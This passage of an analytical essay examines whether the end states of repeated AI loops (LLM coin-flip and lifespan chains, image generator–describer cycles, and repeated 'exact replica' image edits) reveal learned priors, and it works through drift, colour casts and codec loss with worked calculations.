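Cui and Yu apply a similar criticism to one of the tasks that Zhu and Griffiths used to recover GPT-4's priors. At each step, the model receives the number of heads in ten coin flips and predicts the number of heads in 100 flips. The program converts this prediction to a probability and uses it to simulate ten new flips. GPT-4's chains ended at the extremes. If those extremes reflected its prior, the prior would put most of its weight on coins that land the same way nearly every time.

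Suppose instead that the model simply repeats the proportion it observes. After k heads in ten flips it predicts 10k heads in 100, so the next count is a draw from

k(t+1) ~ Binomial(10, k(t)/10)

After ten heads the model predicts 100 out of 100, and the next ten flips are all heads again. Ten tails likewise lead to ten more tails, so both states are absorbing, meaning the chain can enter them but never leave. From any other count, the chance of reaching one of them at the next step is at least 0.2%, so every chain eventually gets stuck in one.

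The starting count determines how often each end occurs. The average of the binomial draw is 10 × k/10 = k, so the average count over many chains never changes. If they all start at 7, their average must still be 7 when every chain has reached either 10 or 0:

10 × P(all heads) + 0 × P(all tails) = 7

The probability of ending at all heads is therefore 0.7, or k/10 for a chain that starts at k. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at proportions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal numbers of chains at each proportion, a model that only repeated proportions would end at all heads half the time and all tails half the time, much like the supposed prior.

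The number of flips per step also matters. The average of k(10 − k), which measures how mixed the flips are, shrinks by a tenth at each step, so 28% of it remains after the 12 steps that Zhu and Griffiths ran. With 1,000 flips per step, the equivalent measure would shrink by only a thousandth each time and would barely change in 12 steps. Whether GPT-4 appeared to believe in two-headed coins would then depend on how many flips per step the experimenter chose.

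A single histogram cannot show which explanation is right, because a Bayesian learner who expected nearly all coins to be two-headed or two-tailed would also predict something close to the observed proportion. But after ten heads this learner would still allow a small chance of tails, so the chain would sometimes leave the extremes, and its distribution would eventually stop depending on where it started. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting count from 0 to 10 and compared the end distributions for six models at temperature 1.

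| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails | Yes, about as the formula predicts |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly all tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads | No |

An end state that depends on the start cannot be a prior in the theorem's sense, but one that is the same from every start may still be an artefact. GPT-4o's chains always reached the same end state, which Cui and Yu traced to the model avoiding one answer, zero heads. If a model repeats every proportion exactly, except that it predicts 5 heads in 100 after ten tails, its chain has a 40% chance of leaving all tails at each step but can never leave all heads. Every chain therefore ends at all heads, even though the model departs from the observed proportion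 for only one of the eleven possible counts.

The life-expectancy task gave the prior view better support. The program draws the man's present age uniformly up to his predicted lifespan, so the present age is most probable if he is about to die. A model that only maximised the likelihood would therefore give his present age as his lifespan, and its chains would shrink towards age 1. None of the six models did this, so they must have used some knowledge of how long people live. It is less clear whether they sampled from that knowledge. The end states of their chains did not depend on the starting points, but the program's random draws would produce the same result even if a model always gave the same answer for the same age. The centre of the end distribution is therefore better evidence than its width.

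### When two models fit no single distribution

Many loops alternate between two models, such as one that draws pictures and one that describes them. Even if each model's probabilities are consistent and it samples from them faithfully, the pair can reach an end state that neither would reach alone. In the invented example below, pictures show day or night, and captions are "bright" or "dark". Each column gives one model's joint distribution, the probability of every combination of picture and caption.

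| Picture and caption | Generator | Describer |
|---|---|---|
| Day, "bright" | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Day, "dark" | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Night, "bright" | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Night, "dark" | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Both models give day pictures a total probability of 0.5, so either one doing both jobs would produce day pictures half the time. In the combined loop, the generator draws a day picture for 90% of "bright" captions (0.18 out of 0.20) and 40% of "dark" ones (0.32 out of 0.80). The describer writes "bright" for 90% of day pictures and 60% of night pictures. The probability that the next picture shows day is therefore

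from day: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

from night: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

The long-run share x of day pictures satisfies 0.15x = 0.70(1 − x), so x is 82%. Neither model favours day pictures, but the describer uses "bright" freely and the generator treats the word as a strong sign of day.

No joint distribution fits both the generator and the describer in this loop. In any joint distribution, the factor by which "bright" raises the odds of a day picture must equal the factor by which a day picture raises the odds of "bright", because both are the same ratio of the four entries. Here the generator's factor is 13.5 and the describer's is 6. Statisticians call such conditional distributions incompatible, and they call alternating between them pseudo-Gibbs sampling. This is common in applied work. *Likelihood-free approximate Gibbs sampling* (2019) mentions one example, chained imputation,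 which fills gaps in a data set by predicting each variable from the others.

The result can also depend on the order of the updates. *The Multiple Quantile Graphical Model* (2016) proves that a fixed order leads to a single end distribution if all the probabilities are positive, but that different orders can lead to different ones. According to *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026), a loop with a fixed order generally has no stationary distribution, because the rule for moving to the next state changes from update to update. Both can be true if the first counts only complete rounds. In the example, day pictures captioned "bright" make up 76% of pairs just after the generator's turn and 74% just after the describer's.

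Rendsburg, Kristiadi and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors*, offer a way to measure incompatibility for a single learner. They work out which prior would make the learner's answer to one observation exactly right, by dividing the probability q(h|d) that it gives each hypothesis by the likelihood:

implied prior of h, given d ∝ q(h|d) / P(d|h)

If different observations imply different priors, no single prior explains the learner's answers, and the chain ends in a mixture of the implied priors, reweighted by the likelihoods. For the learner at temperature 0.5, the implied prior of h1 is 0.98 after a and 0.84 after b. The chain's value of 0.88 is between the two, while the true prior of 0.8 is below both. Rendsburg and colleagues call the end distribution a "Gibbs prior" but treat it as a summary of the learner's bias that becomes less trustworthy as the implied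 priors move apart.

Mixing learners with different priors causes a related problem. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of learners who passed on ten sentences, some of which followed a grammatical rule. In unmixed chains, learners with a weak bias towards the rule ended with 67% of sentences following it, and learners with a strong bias against it ended with 9%. The average of these is 38%, but chains with an equal mix ended at 27%, because the weakly biased learners fell to 36% while the strongly biased ones rose only to 17.5%. If loops between models behave similarly, the end state will mostly reflect whichever model responds less to its input.

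Learners who share a prior and sample from it can still end up with a distribution that differs from the prior if they learn from several others at once. In Smith's simulations, learners gave one of two grammars a prior probability of 0.6 and heard three utterances each. When all three utterances came from one speaker, 60% of the population ended up with the favored grammar. When each utterance could come from a different speaker, at least 98% of the population ended up with the favored grammar if its initial share was above about 45%, and otherwise the other grammar took over.

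### Checks for reading a prior from an end state

A defender of the prior view can accept all these calculations. Maximising often preserves the order of preferences, and slight incompatibility may do little harm. *Reconsidering Dependency Networks* hypothesises that good estimates of the separate conditional distributions lead to a good estimate of the joint one. More importantly, experimenters can change the other parts of the operator. If an end state persists across new starting points, instructions, decoding settings and partner models, the model being studied is the main thing those loops share, so the end state is evidence about it.

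I find this reply persuasive about a model's tendencies, but a tendency need not be a belief about the subject, as GPT-4o's avoidance of zero heads shows. The following checks would distinguish tendencies from beliefs more reliably.

1. Start the loop from very different states and run it long enough for a proportion-repeating chain to get stuck. The end distributions should match.
2. Change how much information each step passes on, for example from ten coin flips to 50. For learners who sample, this alters the speed and not the destination.
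3. Compare temperature 1 with lower settings. An end state that dominates only under greedy decoding may rest on a very small difference in probability.
4. Reword the instruction, change the format and reorder any options. Gu and colleagues found that models' favourites among five options, such as "left" and "up", changed when the list was in a different order.
5. Replace the partner model, and where possible have each model do both jobs alone.
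6. Calculate the implied prior from single answers to several different observations. The results should agree.
7. Use the recovered prior to predict answers outside the loop, and compare it with a uniform prior, as Zhu and Griffiths did for causal judgments.

If the end states still depend on the starting point after the chains have run long enough, they do not reflect a prior. End states that depend on the instruction can still reflect one, because a chat model's prior, in Griffiths and Kalish's broad sense, includes the effect of the prompt. In that case, they are evidence about the model under that prompt.

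## Loops between image generators and image describers

If a loop's end states reflect what its models have learned, runs from very different starting points should reach the same end states in the same proportions. Hintze and colleagues used a varied set of sentences as starting points for their picture experiment. A language model wrote one-sentence scenes of at most 30 words, inspired by randomly chosen words, and a search program kept a pool of 100. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program found the sentence most similar to its neighbours and replaced it if a new one was more unusual. By the end, the average cosine distance between sentences in the pool was 0.90, so most pairs had almost nothing in common. One sentence describes an old book of exactly eight pages that tells a story in a forgotten language.

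Hintze and colleagues ran a loop between two models, starting from 100 sentences. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) drew a picture from each sentence. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, described the picture in 50 words or fewer, and SDXL drew the next picture from that description. The researchers ran the loop for 100 rounds from every sentence at each of seven LLaVA temperatures between 0.1 and 1.3, for a total of 700 runs. SDXL starts every picture from fresh random noise, so even the runs at the lowest temperature were partly random.

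Step-to-step drift settled after around 20 rounds, while cumulative drift levelled off at about 0.85 at low temperatures and nearly 0.87 at high ones. The final descriptions were almost as far from their starting sentences as two unrelated starting sentences were from each other. Part of this distance may come from the first picture, because many starting sentences mention things that a picture cannot show, such as a prime minister's efforts to win public support for a peace deal.

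The run that began with the prime minister first produced a man in a suit against a background of newsprint, then people reading in a library, then the library's architecture, and finally a luxurious room with red sofas. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes the result as a bland formal interior with no people in it, and stresses how quickly the system "forgot" its prompt. The man and the politics disappeared, but the newsprint apparently led to reading, the reading to a library, and the library to a grand room, so the starting sentence may have influenced which stock scene the run reached. The large cumulative drift is compatible with that influence. It also doesn't show that runs share a destination, since a loop that wandered endlessly among unrelated scenes would also end up about 0.9 from its start.

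### Counting the motifs

Hintze and colleagues found evidence for shared destinations by grouping the final descriptions with k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups, k, so that each point is close to the centre of its group. They chose k by the elbow method, taking the value beyond which extra groups reduce these distances only slightly. This gave 12 groups for all 700 final descriptions together, and between 14 and 20 for the 100 descriptions at each temperature.

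These 12 groups, the stock motifs, include stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city scenes at night, sports and pastoral villages. Three (formal interiors, pompous interiors and palatial interiors) are hard to tell apart by their labels, while another combines natural landscapes with animals. The article's abstract describes the end pictures as nearly identical, which may be true within a group but not of lighthouses and sports scenes. Even on a generous reading, the loop tends to end up in one of about a dozen regions rather than in a single end state.

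The number is not very informative, because k-means always returns k groups, whether or not the points form clusters. Suppose the points are spread evenly along a line. With k groups, the average squared distance from a point to the centre of its group is 1/k² of what it was with one group. It falls to 25% with two groups, 11% with three, 6% with four and 4% with five. The curve bends at around three groups even though the line contains no clusters.

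Pooling the temperatures should also never reduce the number of distinct groups. If the runs at temperature 0.1 ended in 16 separate kinds of scene, all 16 would still be present among the 700 pooled descriptions. The fall to 12 suggests that the elbow method's count reflects how finely it grouped the descriptions rather than how many separate kinds of scene there were. Hintze and colleagues' conclusion that the kinds of scene overlap across temperatures is better supported. If each temperature had led to its own set of scenes, the pooled data would have contained around a hundred kinds.

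However, all seven temperatures used the same 100 starting sentences, which could produce the overlap even if those sentences still affect where the runs end. Runs from the sentence about the prime minister, for example, might end in grand rooms at every temperature because of that sentence. A direct test would check whether the seven runs from one starting sentence end closer together than seven runs from different sentences. If they do, the starting sentence still has an effect. Hintze and colleagues did not report this comparison, but they have published the descriptions, so others could make it.

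The late switches between motifs in runs of 1,000 rounds also matter for what the motifs can show about a learned prior, even if such switches are rare. The theorem of Griffiths and Kalish concerns the stationary distribution, and a loop that seldom switches takes a long time to reach it. The article's results section reports only that the picture from round 100 seemed to keep coming back. Its discussion of limitations mentions occasional transitions but does not count them systematically.

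Suppose there are only two motifs, lighthouses and interiors, and that by round 20 a fifth of the runs are producing lighthouses and the rest interiors. On average, a lighthouse run switches to interiors once in 2,000 rounds, and an interior run switches to lighthouses once in 500. Lighthouses would then make up 31% of runs at round 100 and 75% at round 1,000, before levelling off at 80%. The frequencies at round 100 would mostly reflect which basin each starting sentence fell into.

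### Where the stock scenes come from

Hintze and colleagues suggest that the motifs reflect statistical regularities in the training data, which may contain too many stock and tourist photos. They leave this question to future research and did not examine or vary the training data. The explanation is plausible for lighthouses and cathedrals, but none of the 12 motifs is a portrait, even though image collections from the web presumably contain a great many portraits. If the motifs do come from the training data, the loop has not sampled those data evenly.

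The instruction given to LLaVA may also help explain why cathedrals and lighthouses dominate. LLaVA was told to describe images "in vivid, artistic terms", so it will tend to mention dramatic light, rich colour and grandeur whether or not they matter to the scene. SDXL then draws these features, which gives LLaVA more of them to describe in the next round. An easy test would be to ask instead for a plain list of objects and their positions. If cathedrals and lighthouses still dominated, the instruction could not be the main cause.

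Short captions lose information. An uncompressed picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 6.3 million bits to store, while 50 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 780 bits. But naming one of 12 motifs takes fewer than four bits, so the captions could easily have distinguished thousands of different scenes. The loss of information can explain why details change from round to round, but not why the changes lead to palaces. Hintze and colleagues tried longer descriptions with a newer generator but could not compare the drift, because embeddings of long and short texts differ in ways unrelated to meaning. Comparing embeddings of the pictures might avoid this problem.

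The generator's guidance scale could also matter. Hintze and colleagues found the same motifs at every temperature and concluded that they were not artefacts of sampling, but they varied the temperature only for LLaVA. SDXL always ran at its default guidance scale of 7.5. Guidance makes a generator follow its prompt more closely than faithful sampling would. In the usual approximation, a scale of w raises the fit between picture and caption to the power w. If one picture fits a caption twice as well as another, a scale of 7.5 multiplies its odds by about 180 instead of 2. A generator with such strong guidance resembles a learner who nearly always picks the most probable hypothesis, which can turn a slight preference into a dominant end state.

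The choice of describer seems to affect drift more than the choice of generator. Hintze and colleagues combined four generators with four describers and ran each of the 16 pairs for 100 rounds, starting from 40 of the original sentences. The pictures again ended up in groups of similar scenes, with slight differences between pairs. In an analysis of variance, the choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variance in step-to-step drift, the choice of generator explained 0.2%, and particular combinations of the two explained 0.8%.

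The gap between describers and generators may partly reflect how drift was measured. Hintze and colleagues measured it on the descriptions, so a describer's wording affects the measure directly, while a generator affects it only through what the describer writes. Two loops can also take steps of the same size around different scenes, so the analysis reveals little about where they end up. About 85% of the variance remained unexplained and came from differences between runs with the same pair of models. Because every pair started from the same 40 sentences, a further analysis could separate the effect of the starting sentence from chance. The models were also closely related, with two versions of Stable Diffusion among the generators and three variants of LLaVA among the describers, so agreement among the 16 pairs is weaker evidence of a general tendency than it would be if the models were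 unrelated.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* comes closest to repeating the experiment with a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It also isolates the gap-filling more clearly. The describer, a later version of LLaVA, was told to describe only the emotion or activity of people in photographs, in 50 to 60 words. Most descriptions used neutral words such as "person" and "they", so the generator had to supply an age and a gender. After one pass, the people looked younger on average, and more of them looked female in the pictures of emotions.

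The description lost the people's age and gender, and the generator filled them in, which is how the prior view expects drift to begin. However, the researchers also used a LLaVA model to label age and gender, so its labelling could account for some of the shift. A single pass also cannot show where the loop would end. *Banana100* (2026) ran 100 rounds on a more recent model, Nano Banana Pro, but had it copy images directly, without a describer.

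### What survives repeated description

Some researchers use these loops to study which parts of a scene last longest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, propose that a system tends to keep two things together if it has learned a strong connection between them. Their dataset has 150 common concepts, which form 11,175 pairs. For each pair they tested, a language model wrote a description of the two things against a plain white background. The loop then drew and described the scene for five rounds, and the researchers repeated this three times. The strength of the connection between concepts A and B is the share of the 15 resulting descriptions that mention both:

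F(A,B) = (1/15) Σᵢ Σⱼ I(i,j)

Here I(i,j) is 1 if the description from round j of repetition i contains both concepts, and 0 otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues tested 400 pairs of concepts with GPT-4o as the describer and DALL·E 3 as the generator. In 246 of them, at least one description lacked one of the concepts. Some odd combinations were stable, such as a cow with a can of Coke. Among the pairs that lost a concept, F had almost no correlation with how similar the two concepts were in meaning (0.05) and a weak negative correlation with how similar they looked (−0.18). When the researchers repeated the test on systems from the Chinese companies StepFun and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), the values of F for any two systems had a correlation of about 0.5.

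The agreement between companies' systems is evidence that the losses are not limited to one pair of models, but it is less clear that they reflect connections between concepts. In a preliminary test, a single concept shown alone disappeared or changed into something else over five rounds in 26.4% of cases. If two concepts failed independently at that rate, at least one would fail in 46% of games, and each of the 400 pairs had three games in which to fail. The observed share of 61.5% is therefore no higher than one would expect if each concept were lost independently of the other. The correlation between systems could have the same cause, if small or unusual objects are hard for all of them. Subtracting each concept's own rate of loss would give a better measure of the connection.

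Adding a detail to the starting description can change how long a scene lasts. Scenes of something shown on a television broke down in 74% of cases, but the rate fell to 42.7% when Zhao and colleagues also asked for a cartoon style. They picked that style after trying several additions on the same 150 concepts, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. In one longer run with GPT-4o's image generator, a dog on a television screen turned into a dog in a frame and stayed that way, so the end state still depended on the starting subject.

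A loop can also use one model to both generate and describe images. The mismatch that arises when a generator and a describer fit no single joint distribution can still occur, because a model's two abilities can be inconsistent. *The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BAGEL, which correctly recognised from a picture of a chessboard that white was winning, but produced a generic board when asked to draw such a position.

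Mollah and colleagues measured how quickly seven systems lose the content of 400 captioned photographs. They started some loops from the caption and others from the photograph, then averaged the similarity between the start and every later output. In a separate test, an object detector checked whether the pictures still contained the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. Six of the systems were unified models, which combine generation and description to varying degrees. The seventh was a LLaVA model paired with SDXL, nearly the same combination that Hintze and colleagues used.

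The similarity between the original caption and later descriptions stayed at around 0.65 with BAGEL but fell below 0.40 with VILA-U, another unified model. Rapid drift is therefore avoidable, but using one model for both jobs does not prevent it. On the object test, scores fell most sharply for positions and for the pairing of colours with objects. In individual loops, a baseball bat became a spoon, four clocks became a crowd of clocks, and a city appeared around an empty road. LLaVA and SDXL did well on the object test but poorly on overall similarity, so a loop between them could keep a named object, such as a bridge or a tree, for many rounds while the scene around it became increasingly generic.

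These scores measure distance from the start, not whether different loops arrive at the same place. BAGEL might still reach a stock scene after several hundred rounds, only more slowly. Mollah and colleagues support their similarity score by showing that it correlates strongly with human rankings of the models, but those rankings covered only seven systems and only their first-round outputs. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) measure a single round more precisely with their UniCycle benchmark. A model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about what the prompt specified, using only its own picture. Their best model, a version of BAGEL they trained further on its own outputs, scored 46.5 out of 100. Much of the loss can thus occur in one pass, although later passes may lose less because they start from the model's own descriptions.

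Whether a loop starts from text or an image may also matter. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) argues that loops that start from text keep acquiring new details, because a phrase such as "a happy day" fits countless pictures, whereas loops that start from an image stay constrained by it. The results of Mollah and colleagues fit the first claim better than the second. One of their models, Janus 1.3B, reproduced photographs fairly well in the first round but had lost most of the resemblance by the last. After the first description, a loop that began with a photograph has only text to work from, just like a loop that began with a caption.

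### Feeding back image features

Vats and colleagues studied loops that pass on more visual information than a caption does. They trained an image generator, kept it fixed, and had it draw each new picture from the previous one's features, a list of numbers summarising the picture. A separate network trained to classify images produced these features. One experiment ran for 250 rounds on 10,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Another ran for 50 rounds on ImageNet-5, the researchers' selection of 10,000 photographs of cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds.

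The digits lost fine detail slowly and remained recognisable for many rounds. The photographs kept rough signs of their category, but the objects became tangled together. Vats and colleagues use the term "neural resonance" for the way repeated processing concentrates the pictures near a small set of patterns that the loop can sustain. They propose two necessary conditions. The loop must be ergodic, meaning that it approaches the same stationary distribution regardless of its starting point. It must also show directional contraction, in which the pictures vary along fewer and fewer independent directions.

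To count these directions, they use the participation ratio

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the features along direction i. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.22, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them. The ratio fell for both the digits and the photographs. But the average spread within each class of picture rose in both cases, so this is not contraction in the mathematical sense, which would bring all states closer together. The pictures became more varied along a few directions and less varied along the rest.

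The argument for ergodicity is similar to the proof by Zekri and colleagues for language models. The generator adds random noise at nearly every stage of drawing, so any picture has some chance, however small, of leading to any other in one round. Vats and colleagues infer that the loop has a unique stationary distribution. They assume that the network does not compress its output onto a lower-dimensional set. Under this assumption, the loop can always leave the small set of patterns, even though most pictures lie there.

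As with language models, this does not show that the starting image stops affecting the output within any practical number of rounds. Vats and colleagues measured drift with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall distribution of features in two sets of pictures, and found that both step-to-step and cumulative drift levelled off. But the overall distribution would also stop changing if every 3 remained a 3 and every 7 remained a 7, even though the starting digit would still determine the final one. A stricter test would follow individual digits to see whether those that began as 3s eventually became no more likely than the others to be 3s. Because digits stayed recognisable for so long, 250 rounds may not be enough for that to happen.

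For comparison, Vats and colleagues ran CycleGAN, the pair of converters between horses and zebras, for 200 rounds. The images ended as patterns of stripes and texture that varied with the starting picture. The researchers attribute this variation to the lack of randomness in the loop. This is plausible, but CycleGAN also differs from the digit and photograph experiments in its architecture, training and task. Running the same fixed generator with identical noise in every round would isolate the effect of randomness. Fixing the noise in SDXL and using greedy decoding in LLaVA would show whether the late switches between lighthouses and other stock scenes depend on chance.

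## Colour casts and damage in repeated image edits

A loop can also pass on the whole picture. In the simplest loop of this kind, researchers give an image editor a picture and an instruction to change nothing, then feed each output back in. With a perfect editor, every picture would be a fixed point. Real editors do change the picture, and because the instruction requests no change, all the drift comes from the editor. Researchers can bypass or alter the editor's parts one at a time to find out which of them cause the drift.

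### Exact replicas in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. In a thread that began on 27 March, a user on the social network X put a friend's photograph through it 74 times with the prompt "create the exact replica of this image, don't change a thing". Know Your Meme's *Replicate This Image 100 Times* records that the pale, curly-haired friend became a heavier, dark-skinned woman resting her head on her hands. In April, Gene Kogan started from the "Distracted Boyfriend" meme, a stock photograph of a man looking back at a passing woman, and repeatedly asked for the same photo as it would look five seconds later. The young white adults in it also became darker-skinned.

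In a run of 101 copies that began with an image of the actor Dwayne Johnson, his face became distorted, his lips turned blue, and the picture instead ended as brightly coloured abstract art. Language Log's *Replicate evolve the image…* (2025) describes it as the first such run its author had seen turn into "modernism". People share the runs that surprise them, so these examples cannot show how often a loop ends in a particular kind of face.

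Users also noticed that the generator's pictures had a warm, yellowish cast. Freepik, a company that sells AI image tools, measured it by having GPT-4o copy a set of high-quality pictures. A digital picture stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. Freepik's *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling* reports that the averages of all three fell in the copies, and that blue fell most, which makes a picture yellower. Based on the average shifts, Freepik tried adding about 12 levels of blue and 5 of red, but this made dark pictures too bright. Multiplying each channel by its own factor worked better, so the loss in one pass is roughly proportional to brightness.

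GPT-4o also generates every pixel anew, even when an exact answer exists. *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* (2025) reports a test in which the model was asked for a completely black image, with all three colour channels at zero. The result looked black but contained a range of low, non-zero values.

### Two explanations of the changed faces

Scott Alexander suggests in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that a trained bias could explain why a person's apparent race changes over repeated edits. Early image models drew nearly everyone as white, companies corrected for this, and the correction may have left a slight tendency to add diversity. Nobody would notice it in a single picture, but over a hundred copies it could turn a white person into a Black one, after which the loop could only exaggerate the features. Alexander doubts part of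 this explanation because a model might have picked up the same tendency from its training data without deliberate correction.

The other explanation starts with the colour cast. Each copy, including the skin in it, is slightly darker and yellower than the last. The tinted picture doesn't show whether the lighting or the person's complexion is responsible. If the model draws a face to suit the darker skin, the features change too, and the next pass starts from those features.

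*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) provides evidence relevant to both. The study used four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each of two later models, GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. More than 96% of the people looked white. GPT Image 1.5 also produced more men than women, whereas the best-known replica run ended with a dark-skinned woman. Alexander expects the diversity bias to appear when a prompt leaves a person's background open, as these prompts did. However, GPT-4o's generator may have behaved differently in early 2025, and a model may have different tendencies when it edits a photograph than when it generates an image from text alone.

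Balestri also had to correct the colours before estimating skin tone, because warm lighting changes the measured colour of skin without changing its pigmentation. The same ambiguity arises when an editor copies a tinted photograph. Another advantage of the colour explanation is that it starts from a shift Freepik measured, whereas the diversity bias is a conjecture. But a yellow tint does not explain why a face would change sex, a body would change shape, or an image of Dwayne Johnson would become abstract art. Observers also disagreed about who appeared at the end of Kogan's run. Alexander saw caricatures of Black people, while Know Your Meme describes people who looked short, brown and vaguely Asian.

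A simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by rescaling the three colour channels after every pass to match the original photograph's averages, then feeding the corrected copy back in. A diversity bias would still change the faces, but changes that depend on the tint should mostly stop. Whichever explanation is right, the early runs don't fit well with the view that a loop ends in what the model produces most readily, unless the person GPT-4o generated by default was very different from the one its successor generates.

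### How a small shift compounds

A shift that is invisible in one copy can dominate a long run. Suppose each pass changes a blue value x to 0.95x + 4. A value of 128 becomes 125.6, a difference that few people would see. It is about 109 after ten passes and about 84 after fifty. The value approaches 80, the fixed point, because 0.95 × 80 + 4 = 80. After n passes it is

x(n) = 80 + 48 × 0.95ⁿ

since each pass leaves 95% of the distance to 80. This operator is a contraction. Values below 80 rise towards it, and two pixels that start 150 levels apart are only 12 apart after fifty passes, so the picture loses contrast as well as changing colour.

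The same first step can lead to different results if later passes follow other rules. If every pass removes 2.4 levels, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of passes until the channel reaches zero. Random errors of about 2.4 levels per pass, equally likely to go up or down, partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of passes.

| Change at each pass | After 1 pass | After 10 | After 50 |
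|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loss of 2.4 | 125.6 | 104 | 8 |
| Random error of about 2.4 | 128 ± 2.4 | 128 ± 7.6 | 128 ± 17 |
| x becomes 0.95x + 4 | 125.6 | 108.7 | 83.7 |

When random errors are added to the contraction, their combined effect levels off, because each pass shrinks the errors left by earlier ones. With independent errors of 2.4, the value eventually varies by about 7.7 levels either side of 80. Errors that differ randomly from pixel to pixel have little effect on a picture's average colour, since they cancel across hundreds of thousands of pixels. A tint over the whole picture therefore suggests a bias shared across pixels.

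Freepik's measurements cover only one pass, and neither of its corrections can describe a long run. If blue fell by 12 levels each pass, even the highest blue value would reach zero after 22 passes. If it fell by a tenth each pass, a value of 128 would drop below 1 within 50 passes. Yet runs of 74 and 101 copies still produced pictures with recognisable colours, so something must push dark values back up. The low, non-zero values in GPT-4o's "black" image are consistent with this, although GPT-4o generated that image from a text prompt.

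### Newer models

Later editors still drift, but in other directions. *Banana100* asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to replicate 12 pictures exactly over 100 successive steps, with five runs for each setting. Damage became obvious after about 5 to 10 steps. The pictures picked up grain and often a green tint instead of a yellow one. In a grid of cartoon faces, the eyes went from four colours to only red and blue within five steps. The tests left out photorealistic human faces, so they cannot show why the faces changed in 2025.

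Changing the wording or telling the model to remove noise did not prevent the damage. Mirroring the picture at every step, so that two steps should restore it, did not help either. The researchers also tried adding objects to a picture within a single chat session, where the model could have gone back to the earlier, cleaner pictures. The results degraded in a similar way, so a model may not use the original even when it is available.

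Three other editors damaged the same pictures in different ways. Nano Banana 2 Fast added wrinkles along the outlines of objects, FLUX.2 scattered small dots, and Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and copied objects from one side of the picture to the other. The starting pictures and the instruction were the same, so these differences come from the editors, but they do not yet show which part of an editor causes the damage.

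Automatic quality checks mostly missed the damage. *Banana100* tested 23 measures that score a picture without comparing it with an original, and 21 of them gave some heavily damaged pictures better scores than clean ones. On BRISQUE, where lower is better, a clean picture scored 34.1 and its noisy twentieth copy scored −9.8. Nano Banana Pro's summaries of its reasoning first mentioned noise after 20 to 37 steps on average, depending on the picture. An automated loop relying on such checks would have continued long after a person would have stopped it.

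### What the codec contributes

In most open image editors, an encoder compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers called a latent, the generator edits the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The encoder and decoder together are the image codec, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct pictures. Each block of 8 by 8 pixels has 192 colour values, which the codec in Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduces to 4 numbers and the one in the newer FLUX.2 reduces to 32.

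Some loss is unavoidable, but it would not accumulate if the decoder's output always encoded back to the same latent. Only the first round trip would then change the picture. Ordinary codecs lack this property, so every round trip does further damage. *Iterative Multi-granular Image Editing using Diffusion Models* (2023) showed this by passing pictures through an editor 20 times with an empty instruction. The pictures degraded more when the loop converted them to pixels at every step than when it passed the latents on directly.

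Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà-VAE*, removed the generator altogether. They encoded and decoded 179 pictures 25 times and compared the results with the originals, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and the result is in decibels (dB). A higher result is better, and a drop of 20 dB means the typical error is ten times as large.

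| Codec | After 5 rounds | After 15 | After 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary | 22.09 | 13.36 | 9.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, altered | 28.07 | 27.76 | 27.50 |
| FLUX.2, ordinary | 29.86 | 20.03 | 15.00 |
| FLUX.2, altered | 34.98 | 33.10 | 32.01 |

Between rounds 5 and 25, the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 codec lost 12.48 dB, so its typical error grew about fourfold. The altered codec lost 0.57 dB. FLUX.2's ordinary codec was much more accurate at first but lost nearly 15 dB over the same rounds, so a codec that makes good single copies can still perform badly when applied repeatedly.

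The alteration needs no retraining. It splits each block of pixels into a small part x₀, made up of the directions in which pictures vary least, and the remainder x₁. With E for the original encoder and c for a fixed number, the new encoder is

E′(x) = c·x₀ + E(x₁)

To decode a latent z, the new decoder runs the original one, keeps x₁ from its output and replaces x₀ with (z − E(x₁))/c. Encoding the result gives c(z − E(x₁))/c + E(x₁), which equals z. In effect, the decoder adds a small correction to the parts of the picture where viewers are least likely to notice it. The remaining loss comes from rounding pixels to whole numbers when the program saves each picture.

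### What the generator contributes

The generator's own changes cause severe drift even when the codec adds almost none. Libman and colleagues ran a series of edits and reversals with an older editor, InstructPix2Pix, and compared each result with the first edited picture. After 25 rounds, PSNR was 8.6 dB for the ordinary version, 11.3 dB with the altered codec, and 11.1 dB when latents were passed directly between rounds without decoding.

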